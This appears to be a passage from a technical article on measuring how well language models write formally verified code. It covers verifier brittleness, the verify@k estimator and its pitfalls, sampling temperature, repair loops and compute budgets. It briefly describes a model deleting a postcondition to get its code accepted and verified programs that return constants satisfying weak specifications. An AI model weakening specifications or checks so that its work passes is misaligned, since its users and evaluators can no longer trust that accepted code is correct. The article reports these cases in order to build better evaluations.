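Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) gives the example of a function that adds two rational numbers. It verified in Dafny 3.13.1 but not in version 4. After the Dafny team added two intermediate assertions, version 4.3.0 accepted it, but two of five runs with small random changes still failed. When the team moved the main steps into separate lemmas, all five runs succeeded. The command `dafny measure-complexity` runs this kind of repeated check.

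Dafny uses the same random seed by default, according to the documentation of DARUM, a tool for finding brittle proofs. Checking an unchanged file twice with the same version should therefore usually give the same result. The main exception is a time limit in seconds, because a busy machine does less work in the same time. A limit on Z3's resource units, which count the solver's work, is more reproducible. However, Zhou and colleagues caution that these counts leave out some of the work and are not comparable between solver versions, so the solver version still needs to stay fixed.

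Lean is less exposed to this problem because its kernel checks a finished proof instead of searching for one. Tactics can still reach a limit, and a new version of Lean or its mathematical library can break an old proof.

An evaluator should use the same verifier, solver, limits and seed for every model, publish them with the score, and count timeouts and "unknown" results separately from other rejections. Rechecking timed-out attempts with a longer limit is also worthwhile. Unless the solver has a bug, an acceptance on any run means that the solver found a proof, so instability causes false rejections but not false acceptances. An evaluator can therefore count an attempt as verified if any of several checks succeeds, provided that every model gets the same number of checks and the report states that number.

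## Defining and calculating verify@k

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as success, each task yields a list of accepted and rejected attempts. verify@k combines those lists into a single percentage. The calculation is short, but an easy mistake can change the score by more than 20 percentage points.

### From search trials to independent attempts

The metric grew out of work on translating pseudocode into C++. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) described a system that ranked candidate translations for each line of pseudocode, then tried combinations of them, most probable first, until a program compiled and passed a set of public tests or the trial budget ran out. Its main measure was "success rate at B", the share of programs for which the system found an accepted solution within B trials. A trial was one compilation and one run of the public tests, and the final program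 also had to pass hidden tests. On problems that were not in the training data, the basic search succeeded for 26.5% of programs with 10 trials and 39.1% with 3,000. More trials could not have raised the rate above 55.2%, because each of the remaining programs had at least one line with no correct candidate. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) used a similar measure on the same dataset.

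The name pass@k became standard through *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model. Chen and colleagues credit the metric to Kulal and colleagues, but their version measures something different. In Kulal and colleagues' C++ system, the trials are steps in one ordered search that never tries the same program twice, and some versions used compiler errors to choose what to try next. Chen and colleagues sampled many answers independently from the same prompt and counted a problem as solved if any of k samples passed its unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval's 164 problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

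Misu and colleagues kept this definition, replaced the unit tests with the Dafny verifier, and called the result verify@k.

Replacing unit tests with a verifier also changes what the score means for a user. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle with access to the unit tests that picks the best sample, whereas someone using an autocomplete tool usually has no tests to pick with. Someone who has written a formal specification can run the verifier on all k attempts and keep one it accepts, so verify@k can describe a procedure people really use. In the Dafny study, however, the model also wrote the specifications, so acceptance alone did not show which methods were right.

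### Two ways to calculate the score

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The model's true verify@k is the average of this probability over the tasks. The evaluator does not know p and has to estimate verify@k from a limited number of attempts.

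The simplest way to calculate verify@k is to make k attempts at each task, record 1 if the verifier accepts any of them and 0 otherwise, and average over the tasks. This estimate is right on average, but it discards information, because a task with one success in five attempts scores the same as a task with five.

Chen and colleagues use a method that wastes less. The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counts the c that succeed. If someone then picked k of the n attempts at random, what is the chance that at least one of them would be a success? Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the estimate for the task is

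1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and verify@k is the average of these estimates over all N tasks.

If a task has 2 successes in 10 attempts and k is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group of k contains a success and the estimate is 1. If n equals k, there is only one group, and the formula reduces to the direct count.

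The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. If five of the ten attempts are chosen before anyone sees the results, the chance that they include a success is 1 − (1 − p)^5, which is the quantity the evaluator wants. This holds for each of the 252 possible groups of five, and the estimator is the average of their results, so it has the same expected value. Overlap between the groups does not affect the expected value of an average.

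Chen and colleagues prove it with algebra. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of all-failure groups is a sum over every count i from 0 to n − k:

```
expected value of C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
  = Σ  C(n−i, k) / C(n, k) × C(n, i) × p^i × (1−p)^(n−i)
  = Σ  C(n−k, i) × p^i × (1−p)^(n−i)
  = (1−p)^k × Σ  C(n−k, i) × p^i × (1−p)^(n−k−i)
  = (1−p)^k
```

The second line combines the three counting terms into one. The third factors out (1 − p)^k, which leaves the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, and these add up to 1.

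The extra attempts make the result less noisy. For a task with p = 0.2 and k = 5, the standard deviation of a direct count is 0.47. Splitting ten attempts into two batches of five and averaging the results lowers it to 0.33, while applying the estimator to the same ten attempts lowers it to 0.29. Extra attempts reduce the noise within each task but not the uncertainty from having few tasks. The same n attempts also give a score for every k up to n, and these scores never fall as k rises. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 to report values of k up to 100.

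Calculating C(n, k) directly then produces very large numbers and can make the result numerically unstable, so Chen and colleagues simplify the fraction and multiply it out one term at a time. A Python version takes only a few lines:

```python
def task_score(n, c, k):
    assert 1 <= k <= n
    if n - c < k:
        return 1.0
    all_fail = 1.0
    for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
        all_fail *= 1 - k / i
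    return 1 - all_fail

def verify_at_k(results, k):      # results: one (n, c) pair per task
    return sum(task_score(n, c, k) for n, c in results) / len(results)
```

The estimator requires the evaluator to fix n in advance. Stopping work on a task as soon as one attempt succeeds saves money and does not affect a direct count, since further attempts could not change the result. But it biases the estimator upward, because every solved task then ends on a success. A task with a true success rate of 0.5 would get an average verify@1 of about 0.69.

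### Why the simpler formula comes out too low

Many people would instead estimate p as c/n and put it into the formula for the true value, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, the result is 0.672, well below 0.778.

The lower figure, 0.672, is exactly right if p is 0.2, but ten attempts at a task with p = 0.2 do not always produce two successes. The next table lists the possible numbers of successes in ten attempts, how often each occurs, and the value each formula gives.

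| Successes in 10 | Probability | Unbiased estimator | 1 − (1 − c/n)^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 1 | 0.99 or more |
| **Average** | | **0.672** | **0.594** |

The simpler formula gives too low a result on average because its curve flattens as the success rate rises. One success fewer than expected lowers the result by 0.26, while one more raises it by only 0.16, so the errors do not cancel out. Chen and colleagues describe the same fault in terms of sampling, noting that the formula assumes each of the k attempts is put back among the n before the next is drawn. The same failure can then turn up several times in a group of five, which makes an all-failure group more likely.

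For a single task, neither 0.778 nor 0.672 is very reliable. Averaging over a whole benchmark cancels most of the random error, but it does not remove a bias that goes in the same direction on every task.

The bias also depends on n. For the same task, the simpler formula averages 0.52 with 5 attempts, 0.59 with 10, 0.64 with 25 and 0.66 with 100. A model would therefore seem to improve just because the evaluator took more samples, and teams using different values of n could not compare their scores. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remained even when n was more than five times k.

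### Averaging over tasks comes last

Another mistake, pooling attempts across tasks before applying the formula, makes the score too high. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and the model's success rate per attempt is 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. With five attempts, it almost always solves the easy task (0.99999) and solves the hard one 41% of the time, so the true verify@5 is 0.705. Pooling the attempts gives an overall success rate of 0.5, and the formula then gives 1 − 0.5^5, or 0.969.

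Pooling attempts across the two tasks treats each task as having a success rate of 0.5, but extra successes on the easy task don't help verify the hard one. The unbiased estimator doesn't prevent this error if the evaluator applies it to pooled counts. Suppose 9 of 10 attempts succeed on one task and 1 of 10 on the other. For k = 5, the estimator gives 1 and 0.5 when applied to each task separately, for an average of 0.75. Applied to the pooled 10 successes in 20 attempts, it gives 0.984.

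The effect is just as large in real data. In the Dafny study, GPT-4 with the plain prompt verified 32.6% of the tasks at k = 1. If all 178 tasks had shared that success rate, GPT-4 would have verified 86% of them in five attempts. It actually verified 58%, because it nearly always succeeded on some tasks and nearly always failed on others.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder error, in which n is the number of unit tests run on one submission and c is the number that pass. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, although it is wrong and was the only attempt. A program that passes 2 of 5 gets a 1. In the paper's synthetic benchmark of three simulated agents, this error raised the average score from 0.04 to 0.97. The paper's only example of code containing the error is its own, so it is unclear how common the error is. The equivalent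 in verification would be to set n to the number of verification conditions in a file and c to the number that the solver proves. In both cases, n should be the number of complete, independent attempts.

### The scores for GPT-4 and PaLM-2

The full results from Misu and colleagues show how much the choice of k matters. They cover three prompts. The first contains only a plain description of the task, and the signature prompt adds the method's signature and three test cases. The third is longer and includes worked examples that the system retrieves for their similarity to the task.

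| Model and prompt | Temperature | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 0.75 | 58 (32.6%) | 92 (51.7%) | 104 (58.4%) |
| GPT-4, signature | 0.75 | 59 (33.1%) | 88 (49.4%) | 95 (53.4%) |
| GPT-4, retrieved examples | 0.5 | 86 (48.3%) | 105 (59.0%) | 114 (64.0%) |
| PaLM-2, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM-2, signature | 0.5 | 12 (6.7%) | 9 (5.1%) | 12 (6.7%) |
| PaLM-2, retrieved examples | 0.5 | 30 (16.9%) | 43 (24.2%) | 52 (29.2%) |

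With retrieved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 28 more tasks than with the plain prompt when it had one attempt per task, but only 10 more when it had five. The longer prompt could therefore look like a large improvement or hardly worth using, depending on which value of k a reader saw.

These look like direct counts. Every entry is a whole number of tasks, whereas the estimator would normally produce fractions.

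In the table, PaLM-2 with the signature prompt verified 12 tasks at k = 1 but 9 at k = 3. If the three attempts had included the single attempt, the count could not have fallen, because every task verified at k = 1 would also have been verified at k = 3. Unless the table has an error, the researchers must have generated new attempts for at least one of the two columns. They may have run each value of k separately, but the paper does not describe the procedure. A copying error is also possible, since GPT-4's score at k = 3 with the plain prompt is 53.37% (95 tasks) in the paper's text but 92 tasks in the table.

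Separate runs are legitimate and each count is unbiased, but the differences between columns then mix the benefit of extra attempts with luck. The difference between PaLM-2's 9 at k = 3 and 12 at k = 5 may be only luck, and GPT-4's rise from 92 to 104 is also somewhat uncertain. Separate runs of one, three and five attempts would have used nine attempts per task. Pooling those attempts (n = 9) and applying the estimator would have given all three scores with less noise, and the scores could not have fallen as k increased.

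### How temperature changes the score

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures give less probable tokens a better chance of being picked.

If temperature 0 removes all the randomness, every attempt at a task is the same. The model either always solves the task or never does, as Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) point out in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, so verify@100 is no higher than verify@1. PaLM-2's scores of zero with the plain prompt came from attempts at temperature 0, so its five attempts probably tested little more than one would have.

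Some randomness is therefore necessary for k to matter, and the best amount can depend on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. They explain that higher temperatures produce more varied samples, and that the metric requires only one correct sample.

Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, shows that variety alone cannot explain why the best temperature rises with k. For a single task, 1 − (1 − p)^k rises whenever p rises, so the temperature with the highest p is best at every k. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with k only because different tasks respond to temperature differently.

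Jeong's example has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. At temperature t, the success rate is 0.60 − 0.30t on the easy tasks and 0.25 + 0.15t on the hard ones, so more randomness hurts the easy tasks and helps the hard ones. These formulas give the following scores:

| Temperature | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **42.5%** | 87.6% | 97.2% |
| 0.54 | 38.4% | **90.5%** | 98.9% |
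| 0.67 | 37.5% | 90.3% | **99.0%** |

At k = 1, a percentage point gained on a hard task offsets a point lost on an easy one, but the easy tasks lose more than the hard tasks gain. At k = 5, the model still solves almost all the easy tasks, so doing worse on each attempt at them has little effect on the score. The effect of a small change in p is proportional to k(1 − p)^(k − 1), so at temperature 0 and k = 5, a point on a hard task changes the score about 12 times as much as a point on an easy one. This example treats attempts at temperature 0 as independent, which real ones are not.

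The best temperature does not necessarily rise with k. Jeong also gives an example in which it falls, because most tasks are hard ones that benefit strongly from randomness even on the first attempt.

Experiments on real models also show that tasks differ in this way. Orly and colleagues tested four models of up to 20 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and reasoning questions, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The best temperature was 0 for some questions and higher for others. The ideal mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit k. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that on competition mathematics, scores at different temperatures were close for small k but further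 apart by k = 1,024. None of these experiments used a verifier, so the best temperature for Dafny or Lean could be quite different.

Misu and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for each combination of model and prompt. They chose the one with the highest verify@5 and used it for all three values of k. Their k = 1 scores may therefore be lower than the models could have reached, and comparisons at k = 1 may partly reflect settings chosen for k = 5.

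The researchers also tuned their settings on 50 of the 178 tasks used for the reported score, so those 50 tasks are no longer an independent test. The effect is probably small, because there were only four temperatures to choose from, and a five-point gain on the 50 tasks would raise the overall score by about 1.4 points. They could have avoided the problem by tuning on some of the 117 suitable problems they had left out of the study to save money, or by reporting the score on the other 128 tasks separately.

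An evaluator should choose the temperature using tasks that do not count towards the score, and tune every model equally. If one k matters most, it makes sense to tune for that k and say so. When scores for several values of k come from one set of attempts, they all share a temperature, which may not be the best one for each k.

### What a reader needs to recompute a score

A verify@k score at one k is a weak guide to the score at another. GPT-4's 32.6% at k = 1 is compatible with any verify@5 from 32.6% to 86.1%. Verify@5 would be 32.6% if attempts at each task either always or never succeeded, and 86.1% if every task had the same success rate. A reader needs n and c for every task to narrow this range.

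The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per attempt, giving the task, the attempt number and the outcome. Anyone can then recalculate verify@k for any k up to n, or leave out tasks that turn out to be faulty. The report should also state:

- whether the score is a direct count or comes from the estimator, and whether the scores for different k share attempts
- the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature and any other sampling settings, such as a limit on output length
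- which tasks the evaluator used to choose those settings
- the verifier and solver versions and their limits
- how the calculation treats attempts that contain no code

A refusal should count as an attempt. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 sometimes replied with an explanation of why they could not write the method. Misu and colleagues filtered those replies out before analyzing the code but still divided by all 178 tasks, so a task with no usable reply counted as a failure. With the estimator, dropping such replies from n can inflate the estimate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which two succeed, four fail and four contain no code. With all ten attempts included, verify@5 for the task is 0.778. Without the four replies that contain no code, n is 6 and only four failures remain, so every group of five contains a success and the estimate is 1.

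Recent papers often describe the verifier well, which helps others repeat the experiment. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) specifies Dafny 4.11.0 with its bundled Z3, a limit of 120 seconds, two cores, and warnings treated as errors. *SkillForge* (2026), a system for generating verified Dafny programs, gives its Dafny and Z3 versions, a 30-second limit for each check, and a limit of five iterations. It ran GPT-5.5 at temperature 0, rising to 0.3 for retries after progress had stalled. Those five iterations are not independent attempts, because the system repairs its program between checks. The estimator with n = 5 would therefore not apply.

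## Counting attempts when the model gets feedback

verify@k assumes that the k attempts at a task are independent, so that each starts from the same prompt and none depends on how the others went. Many current systems don't work that way. Some use a repair loop, which returns the verifier's errors to the model and asks for a corrected version. Others search for a proof by assembling many smaller pieces. In both cases "one attempt" can mean several things, and the score depends on which of them the evaluator counts.

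### One repair loop, three counts

Suppose a model has to write `FindSmallest` from its signature and specification, with up to ten rounds of repair. A run might go like this:

1. The model writes a method with a syntax error, and Dafny reports the line.
2. The model corrects the syntax. Dafny reports that it cannot prove the second postcondition.
3. The model deletes the second postcondition. The evaluator's script compares the specification with the original and rejects the file without running Dafny.
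4. The model restores the postcondition and adds the missing invariant. Dafny accepts the method.

This run has one final output, four model calls and three verifier calls. An evaluator could record the same success at k = 1, k = 4 or k = 3.

The estimator for independent attempts does not work on the calls within a run. With n = 4 and c = 1, it would give a verify@1 of 25%, the chance that a call picked at random from the four succeeded. But the successful fourth call depended on the errors from the first three. In a repair loop, the chance of success within k rounds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), where each p is the chance that a round succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. For independent attempts at one task, these chances are all equal. In a loop, they can rise as the model gets closer to a proof, or fall close to zero if it keeps returning to the same wrong idea.

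An evaluator can still report the share of tasks solved within a given number of rounds, as long as the score is labeled in rounds. Alternatively, the evaluator can count each whole run as one attempt and start several fresh runs of each task. Those runs are independent, so the estimator applies again, with n as the number of runs. This makes k well defined, but k doesn't reflect how much work a run involves.

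### Prometheus: five runs, many more calls

*Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) describes Prometheus, a system that adds missing proof annotations to Dafny code. It first asks a model to split a program into methods with at most one loop each. It then builds a tree of lemmas for each method. When Dafny cannot prove an assertion or an invariant, the model can propose a smaller lemma that would help, which becomes a new node in the tree. Once all the pieces verify, the model merges them back into the original program.

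Each node allows up to ten generations. If they all fail, the system can retry the node at a lower temperature, so a single node can use about 20 generations. If the retry also fails, the system returns to the parent node. It also uses a second model, o4-mini, to judge whether the code looks provable.

Wang and colleagues report verify@5 for Prometheus and count one run of the whole system as one attempt. On 22 array programs based on LeetCode problems, Prometheus verified 19 (86%) in five runs, and the baseline verified 15 (68%). The four extra programs all have nested loops. The baseline is itself a repair loop, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, the main model in Prometheus, receives Dafny's errors and tries again.

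Both systems had the same time budget of five runs of up to 500 seconds each. Each model call and each Dafny check could take at most 20 seconds, so a baseline run that used all its time would have fitted in at least 12 rounds of one call and one check, or at least 60 rounds over five such runs. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of calls or tokens for either system, so it is unclear whether Prometheus made more use of the model in the same time. Prometheus also had o4-mini's judgments and hand-written advice on common Dafny problems, which the baseline apparently lacked. The 18-point difference is therefore a fair measure of the whole system under equal time limits, but it does not isolate the benefit of splitting programs into pieces.

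A second experiment used eight harder programs, with 1,500 seconds per run and a proof outline written by a person. Here the paper gives the number of successes in five runs for each program, so the estimator can show what happens with fewer runs:

| Runs allowed per program | Baseline | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 45% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 65% |
| 5 | 25% | 87.5% |

Prometheus solved seven of the eight programs at least once, but only 18 of its 40 runs succeeded. A single run on a similar program would fail more often than not, and could take up to 25 minutes.

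### Budgets in time, tokens or calls

When two systems do different amounts of work per attempt, an evaluator can fix a budget and compare how many tasks each system solves within it. Each of the three usual budgets allows a different comparison.

| Budget | What it makes comparable | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long a user waits | Hardware, server load, and how many calls run in parallel |
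| Generated tokens | How much text the model produces | Price per token, length of the prompts, and time spent in the verifier |
| Model calls | How many times the model can answer | Length of each answer and of the reasoning before it |

Thakur and colleagues limit time instead of attempts in CLEVER. Their metric is pass@k-seconds, where k is the number of seconds allowed, which they set to 600. The four stages of a task share this time, and the model can retry each stage as often as time allows, so a faster model gets more tries. Extra time does not always help, because in the published procedure the first stage ends as soon as a specification compiles. If that specification is wrong, the model spends the rest of its time on an equivalence proof that cannot succeed.

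The time limit can also change a comparison. On the easiest of the eight harder programs, the baseline needed 23 seconds on average and Prometheus needed 73, so a very short limit would have favored the baseline. Prometheus solved two of the programs only once each, after 793 and 1,396 seconds, and would have solved neither under the first experiment's 500-second limit.

Token budgets avoid the dependence on hardware. Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues (2024) define pass@T in *VerMCTS* as the chance of success within T generated tokens. They introduced it because one run of their tree search takes far more computation than sampling one program, which makes pass@k unfair to plain sampling. To estimate pass@T, they run each problem several times and stop each run when it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of tokens. For any T up to that maximum, the estimate is the share of runs that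 succeeded within T tokens. Stopping a run at its first success doesn't affect this estimate, which depends only on whether each run succeeded within T tokens.

VerMCTS writes a program piece by piece and has the verifier check each partial program before continuing. On 15 problems in Dafny and Coq (now called Rocq), it beat repeated sampling of whole programs by about 30 percentage points at 5,000 tokens. A method that showed the model the verifier's error messages did worse than all the others, including plain sampling. The model had 34 billion parameters and dated from 2023, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that it may have been bad at responding to errors in Dafny and Coq.

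pass@T counts only the tokens that the model generates. A repair loop also has to send the old program and its errors back to the model in every round, and on a long file that input can cost more than the answer. An evaluator who cares about money should count both.

Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoICE*, matched the number of model calls instead. AutoICE generates C code with specifications, starting from five candidates that it combines and revises over up to five generations. The comparison system is a loop that repairs a single program using the verifier's errors. With the paper's settings, AutoICE makes at most 40 calls on average, so Luo and colleagues capped the repair loop at 40. The match is approximate because AutoICE decides at random whether to revise each new candidate, so a run that goes through all five generations can use from 30 to 50 calls.

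The cap shows how much "Pass@1" can cover. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the larger of the two datasets (56 tasks), the scores were:

| Method | Model calls per run | Average Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 1 | 43.9% | 69.6% |
| Repair loop | 10.8 on average | 85.4% | 98.2% |
| AutoICE | 9.9 on average | 90.4% | 98.2% |

Luo and colleagues use "Pass@1" for a single model call with the direct prompt and for a run of about ten calls with AutoICE or the repair loop. The direct prompt's Pass@5 is closer in number of calls to the other methods' Pass@1, but it still uses only about half as many. Comparing AutoICE with the repair loop is fairer. AutoICE leads by five points when each method has one run, but the lead disappears when each has five. The models wrote their own specifications in this study, so all of these figures measure only how often the verifier accepted their output.

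### Whether feedback beats another try

A score that rises with more rounds of repair does not show that the feedback helped, because the model might have done as well with independent attempts and no feedback. In DafnyBench, an early example, Loughridge and colleagues gave models up to ten attempts at each program and returned Dafny's error messages after each failure. The best models succeeded on about 54% of the programs on the first try and levelled off at about 65% after roughly five. Loughridge and colleagues suggest that the scores levelled off because the models made poor use of the messages or struggled with the task itself. But scores from independent attempts would also have levelled off, because the easy programs get solved first and the hard ones remain. Only a comparison with independent attempts could have separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of trying more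 times.

When a model retries with an error message, it gets another attempt and sees both its previous program and the error. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separates these effects by comparing retries with the unchanged prompt, retries that add the previous program, and retries that add both the program and the error information. For models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on short Python problems, retrying with the unchanged prompt worked better than self-repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tests larger models, also on Python. Repair matched or beat five independent samples for three of four models and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens for all four. This comparison is less controlled because the repair runs used temperature 0 and the independent samples used 0.8. Repair can also stop at the first success, which may account for some of the token savings.

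Results for proofs are also mixed. Zhao and colleagues gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B a fixed number of generations on AlgoVeri, used either as separate attempts or in chains of up to 15 rounds. The chains did no better than separate attempts, and often did worse. Gemini-3 Flash kept improving with more rounds in Dafny and Verus, but it was not included in the equal-budget test, so it is not known whether fresh attempts would have helped it as much. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) found a clearer benefit in Lean. On 1,990 theorems, adding one repair step solved more than sampling alone at essentially every time limit, while a second and third step added much less.

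AxDafny has one of the largest reported gains. In each iteration, one model call writes the complete Dafny file and Dafny checks it. A second call reviews the file for cheating, and a third updates notes on what has gone wrong so far. The next iteration starts from those notes, the full previous attempt, and its feedback. With a budget of 20 iterations, one final output can take up to 60 model calls.

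Breen and colleagues compare repeated attempts with feedback to one direct attempt. With feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on DafnyBench rose from 68.5% to 92.7%, with most of the gain in the first five iterations. On their 250 contest problems, where the model also has to write the code, GPT-5.5's score rose from 11.6% to 56.4% and was still improving in later iterations.

These gains measure the whole system and don't show how much feedback contributes. A model that succeeds on 11.6% of tasks in one attempt could succeed on anywhere from 11.6% to 91.5% in 20 independent attempts, depending on how its successes are spread over the tasks. The 56.4% falls well inside that range. Error messages probably contribute something, since a missing invariant is often the only problem, but the experiment can't rule out that they contribute nothing. To attribute gains to feedback, an evaluator should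 also run the same model on fresh attempts with the same budget, at a temperature above 0 so that the attempts differ.

### Solved by any model

All four headline rates in the vericoding paper, for Dafny, Verus, Lean and DafnyBench, count a task as solved if any of several models solved it. The three main results used nine models, each with up to five rounds on most tasks and ten on the large-number tasks. Most tasks could therefore use up to 45 model calls before counting as a failure, and large-number tasks up to 90.

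This is best-of-k with k = 9, where each attempt is a repair loop run by a different model. To get the same result, a user would have to pay for all nine models, and adding a tenth could raise the score but not lower it. The rate is therefore not comparable to a single model's. Bursuc and colleagues make that comparison when they describe progress on DafnyBench as a rise from 68% to 96%. The best single model scored 68% in 2024 and 89% in 2025.

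Combining models helps most when they solve different tasks. On the 62 large-number tasks in Dafny, the best model solved 25.8% and all nine models together solved 48.4%. On 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, GPT-5 alone solved 38.0% and the combination solved only 41.8%. Part of any gain comes from the extra attempts, because nine runs of one model would also solve more tasks than one run. Bursuc and colleagues did not test repeated runs of one model, so their results don't show how much the variety of models added.

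### Why varied programs can help

Variety can also come from the programs. In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) had OpenAI models write four programs for each of 73 tasks for the verifier Why3. The programs used either arrays or lists, and either loops or recursion. All of them passed tests before the proof stage, which allowed two rounds of repair.

Recursion over arrays was the most successful of the four versions, verifying for 44 tasks. There were 49 tasks for which at least one version verified. The repair rounds raised the number of verified programs from 96 to 154 out of 292.

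Different versions can succeed on different tasks because they need different proofs. A loop needs an invariant that summarizes everything processed so far. A recursive function often has the same structure as the specification, so the verifier can use the function's own contract at each recursive call. Using lists avoids most proofs that an index is in bounds but requires lemmas about how lists are built up. If a model cannot find the invariant for a loop, ten more attempts at that loop may all fail at the same point, whereas a recursive version may not need the invariant. Repeating attempts barely helps when p in the formula for independent attempts is close to zero, but switching to a different kind of program changes p.

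The gain was modest because success depended mostly on the task. All four versions verified for 24 tasks, and none did for another 24. If the four results had been independent, about 95% of the tasks would have had at least one verified version, instead of 67%.

Yu and Martins did not test whether four programs of the same kind would also have solved some of the extra five tasks. Luo and colleagues came closer to testing this. With a 32-billion-parameter model, AutoICE's average success rate per run fell from 75% to 60% when all its candidates started from the same prompt instead of from two prompting strategies. The test covered only 12 tasks, and the share solved in five runs did not change.

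Varying the program can also change the problem it solves. The array and list versions had separate specifications, and Yu and Martins did not prove them equivalent. An evaluator who fixes the signature and specification in advance can vary the algorithm but usually not the input type.

### What to record for every run

Each run should have its own row in the results file, with these entries:

- the task, the run number, and whether the run started fresh or had access to earlier attempts or notes
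- the outcome, the round in which the verifier accepted the program, and the reason the run ended if it failed
- the number of calls to each model, including those that only review, plan or summarize
- the number of verifier calls, including checks of partial programs and separate lemmas
- input and output tokens for each model
- elapsed time, the hardware, and the number of calls that ran in parallel
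- any help from a person, such as a proof outline

The report should state the limits on each of these and how the system chose its final output. If several models or kinds of program contributed to a score, the file needs a separate row for each so that readers can work out the best single result.

With these records, readers can calculate the success rate for a smaller budget by counting a run as a success only if it succeeded within that budget. This works if the system behaves the same way regardless of its budget. A system that adjusts to its budget, for example by lowering the temperature as it nears the limit, needs a new set of runs for each budget.

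## Reading a score that rests on a few tasks

Even a perfectly recorded score would have been different if the evaluator had run the models again or picked other tasks. The difference is usually a couple of points with thousands of tasks, but it can easily be 20 points with a dozen.

*From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight models Gemma 4-31B and GPT-OSS-120B reached verification success rates of 90.91% and 81.82% in Dafny, the latter up from zero. These rates correspond to 10 and 9 tasks out of 11.

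### Ten of eleven

The dataset behind these figures, NL2VC-60, has 60 problems from the UVa Online Judge, a programming-contest site. The descriptions average more than 179 words, which is long for this field. Erfan and colleagues removed details that matter only in a contest, such as the input format, and spent about 350 hours writing a verified Dafny solution for each problem. They tested seven models on 11 randomly chosen problems.

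There were three prompting strategies. The model received either the description alone or the description with a method signature, and in the third strategy a repair loop of up to ten rounds followed one of those two prompts. The models always wrote the specification as well as the code and proof. Without repair, the researchers measured verify@k for k = 1, 3 and 5. They ran everything at five temperatures and reported the best one for each model and prompt:

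| Tasks solved out of 11, at the best temperature | Description, k = 5 | Signature, k = 5 | Description with repair | Signature with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Codestral-22B | 3 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.6-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The two headline figures come from different columns. Gemma solved 10 using repair from the description alone, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 9 using repair with a signature. With the signature, Gemma also solved 9.

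The value of k for the repair results is unclear. The 90.91% appears as a verify@5 score in the text, but the results table doesn't include k. A solved task may therefore have taken up to ten repairs in one run or up to 50 over five runs.

Because the models wrote their own specifications, Erfan and colleagues also ran verified programs on tests from uDebug, a site where contest programmers share difficult inputs. They found "several instances" of verified code that failed, for example by returning a constant that satisfied a weak postcondition. They don't say how many, and they name a second metric, functional@k, but report no values for it. It is unclear whether a program had to pass these tests to count as a success. They define verify@k only by whether Dafny verifies the program, but when discussing limitations they say that all verified methods had to pass the tests.

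A separate table of errors adds to the doubt about the score. It lists 466 of 495 runs as verified for Qwen 3.6-35B with the signature prompt, but in the main results the same model and prompt succeeded in only 7 of 55 single attempts, so the two tables cannot be measuring the same thing. The researchers checked by hand for weak specifications, and perhaps the main results leave out programs that had them, but the paper does not say so. The score would fall by nine points for each of the 10 solved tasks whose verified programs were all wrong.

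### How wide the interval is

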